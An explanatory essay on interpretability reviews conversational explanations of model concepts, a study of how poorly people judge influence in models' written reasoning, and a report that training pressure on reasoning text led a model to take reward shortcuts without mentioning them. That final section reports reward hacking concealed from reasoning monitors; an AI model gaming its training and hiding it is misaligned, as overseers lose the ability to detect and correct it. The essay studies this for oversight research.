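One of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, builds on earlier work in which researchers taught grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. A future system might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then use puzzles just beyond the player's ability to teach a new concept with a made-up name, such as "super_chess_37", and answer the player's questions. This would apply Hewitt and colleagues' argument that people need new words for some machine concepts.

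Kim and colleagues note that a conversation with a model follows what the user finds useful, so it may miss important behaviour and is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation. It also depends on the model cooperating. They consider direct inspection of the internals better suited to safety-critical work with a model that might deceive its users. But they also suggest questioning such a model while researchers switch off parts of it, in the hope that its answers will contradict what the researchers can see.

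That might catch a lie, but even an honest, cooperative model can describe its own workings wrongly because it has no accurate information about them. Teaching chess avoids this problem, since the player can test the new concept on the board. A claim about which neurons produced an answer has to be tested with an experiment like Arora and colleagues'.

Evaluation is difficult because what the user says determines what the model explains next, so researchers can't give the same explanation to two groups of people and compare the results. Even experts with the same training may prefer different kinds of explanation, and a small change in a question can produce a very different reply. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users where appropriate, but maintain that the decisive measure is still whether people do better at a real task, such as finding a fault in a model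 faster. Wang and colleagues' experience with machine raters is a reason for caution about replacing users with models. The model could also write a summary of the conversation at the end for others to check.

### Do readable words show how a model got there?

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This text seems to need no translation, so it is a good test of whether readable words are enough. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones.

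One study tested whether earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones, using the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 each wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. The study deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. The models ran without randomness, so any change came from the deletion. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as influence, and 8 or more counted as no influence.

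Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a problem, the reasoning up to a marked sentence, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the marked sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the marked sentence would begin without the influential sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but that answer was right for only 10 of them.

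People scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen-3's (20.9 per cent). The Qwen-3 score is below chance, so something in that text must have led people to choose the wrong sentences.

A sample question suggests what that might be. In the problem, James runs 60 metres in each sprint, and the marked sentence repeats this. One option is an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model next writes what it should find first.

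A reader who picked the sentence with the distance would have sensibly answered a different question: where the information came from. Deleting that sentence changes little because the number is still in the problem. For the same reason, the deletion test can miss any sentence whose content appears twice, much as pruning scores can undervalue one of two weights that carry the same signal. A remark without content can change which sentence comes next, but not the final answer.

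The study is therefore strong evidence that people can't predict how a model's text would change if part of it were missing, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer, which the questions did not cover. The problems were also easy, and both models solved all of them. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should investigate reasoning text as an artefact and not take it at face value. This seems right even if the study only shows that people predict such changes poorly, because the participants could not tell from the text alone when they were wrong.

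### When training changes the words

Developers also read a model's reasoning text to catch misconduct, such as taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. This works only if the model writes about its shortcuts, and training can change whether it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety and security for the model in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training can hide shortcuts, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

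The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If actual shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

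Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, rather than longer training alone, although this comparison covers only two runs.

Nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would have caught many of them. But anyone who judged the training by how often shortcuts appeared there would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse.
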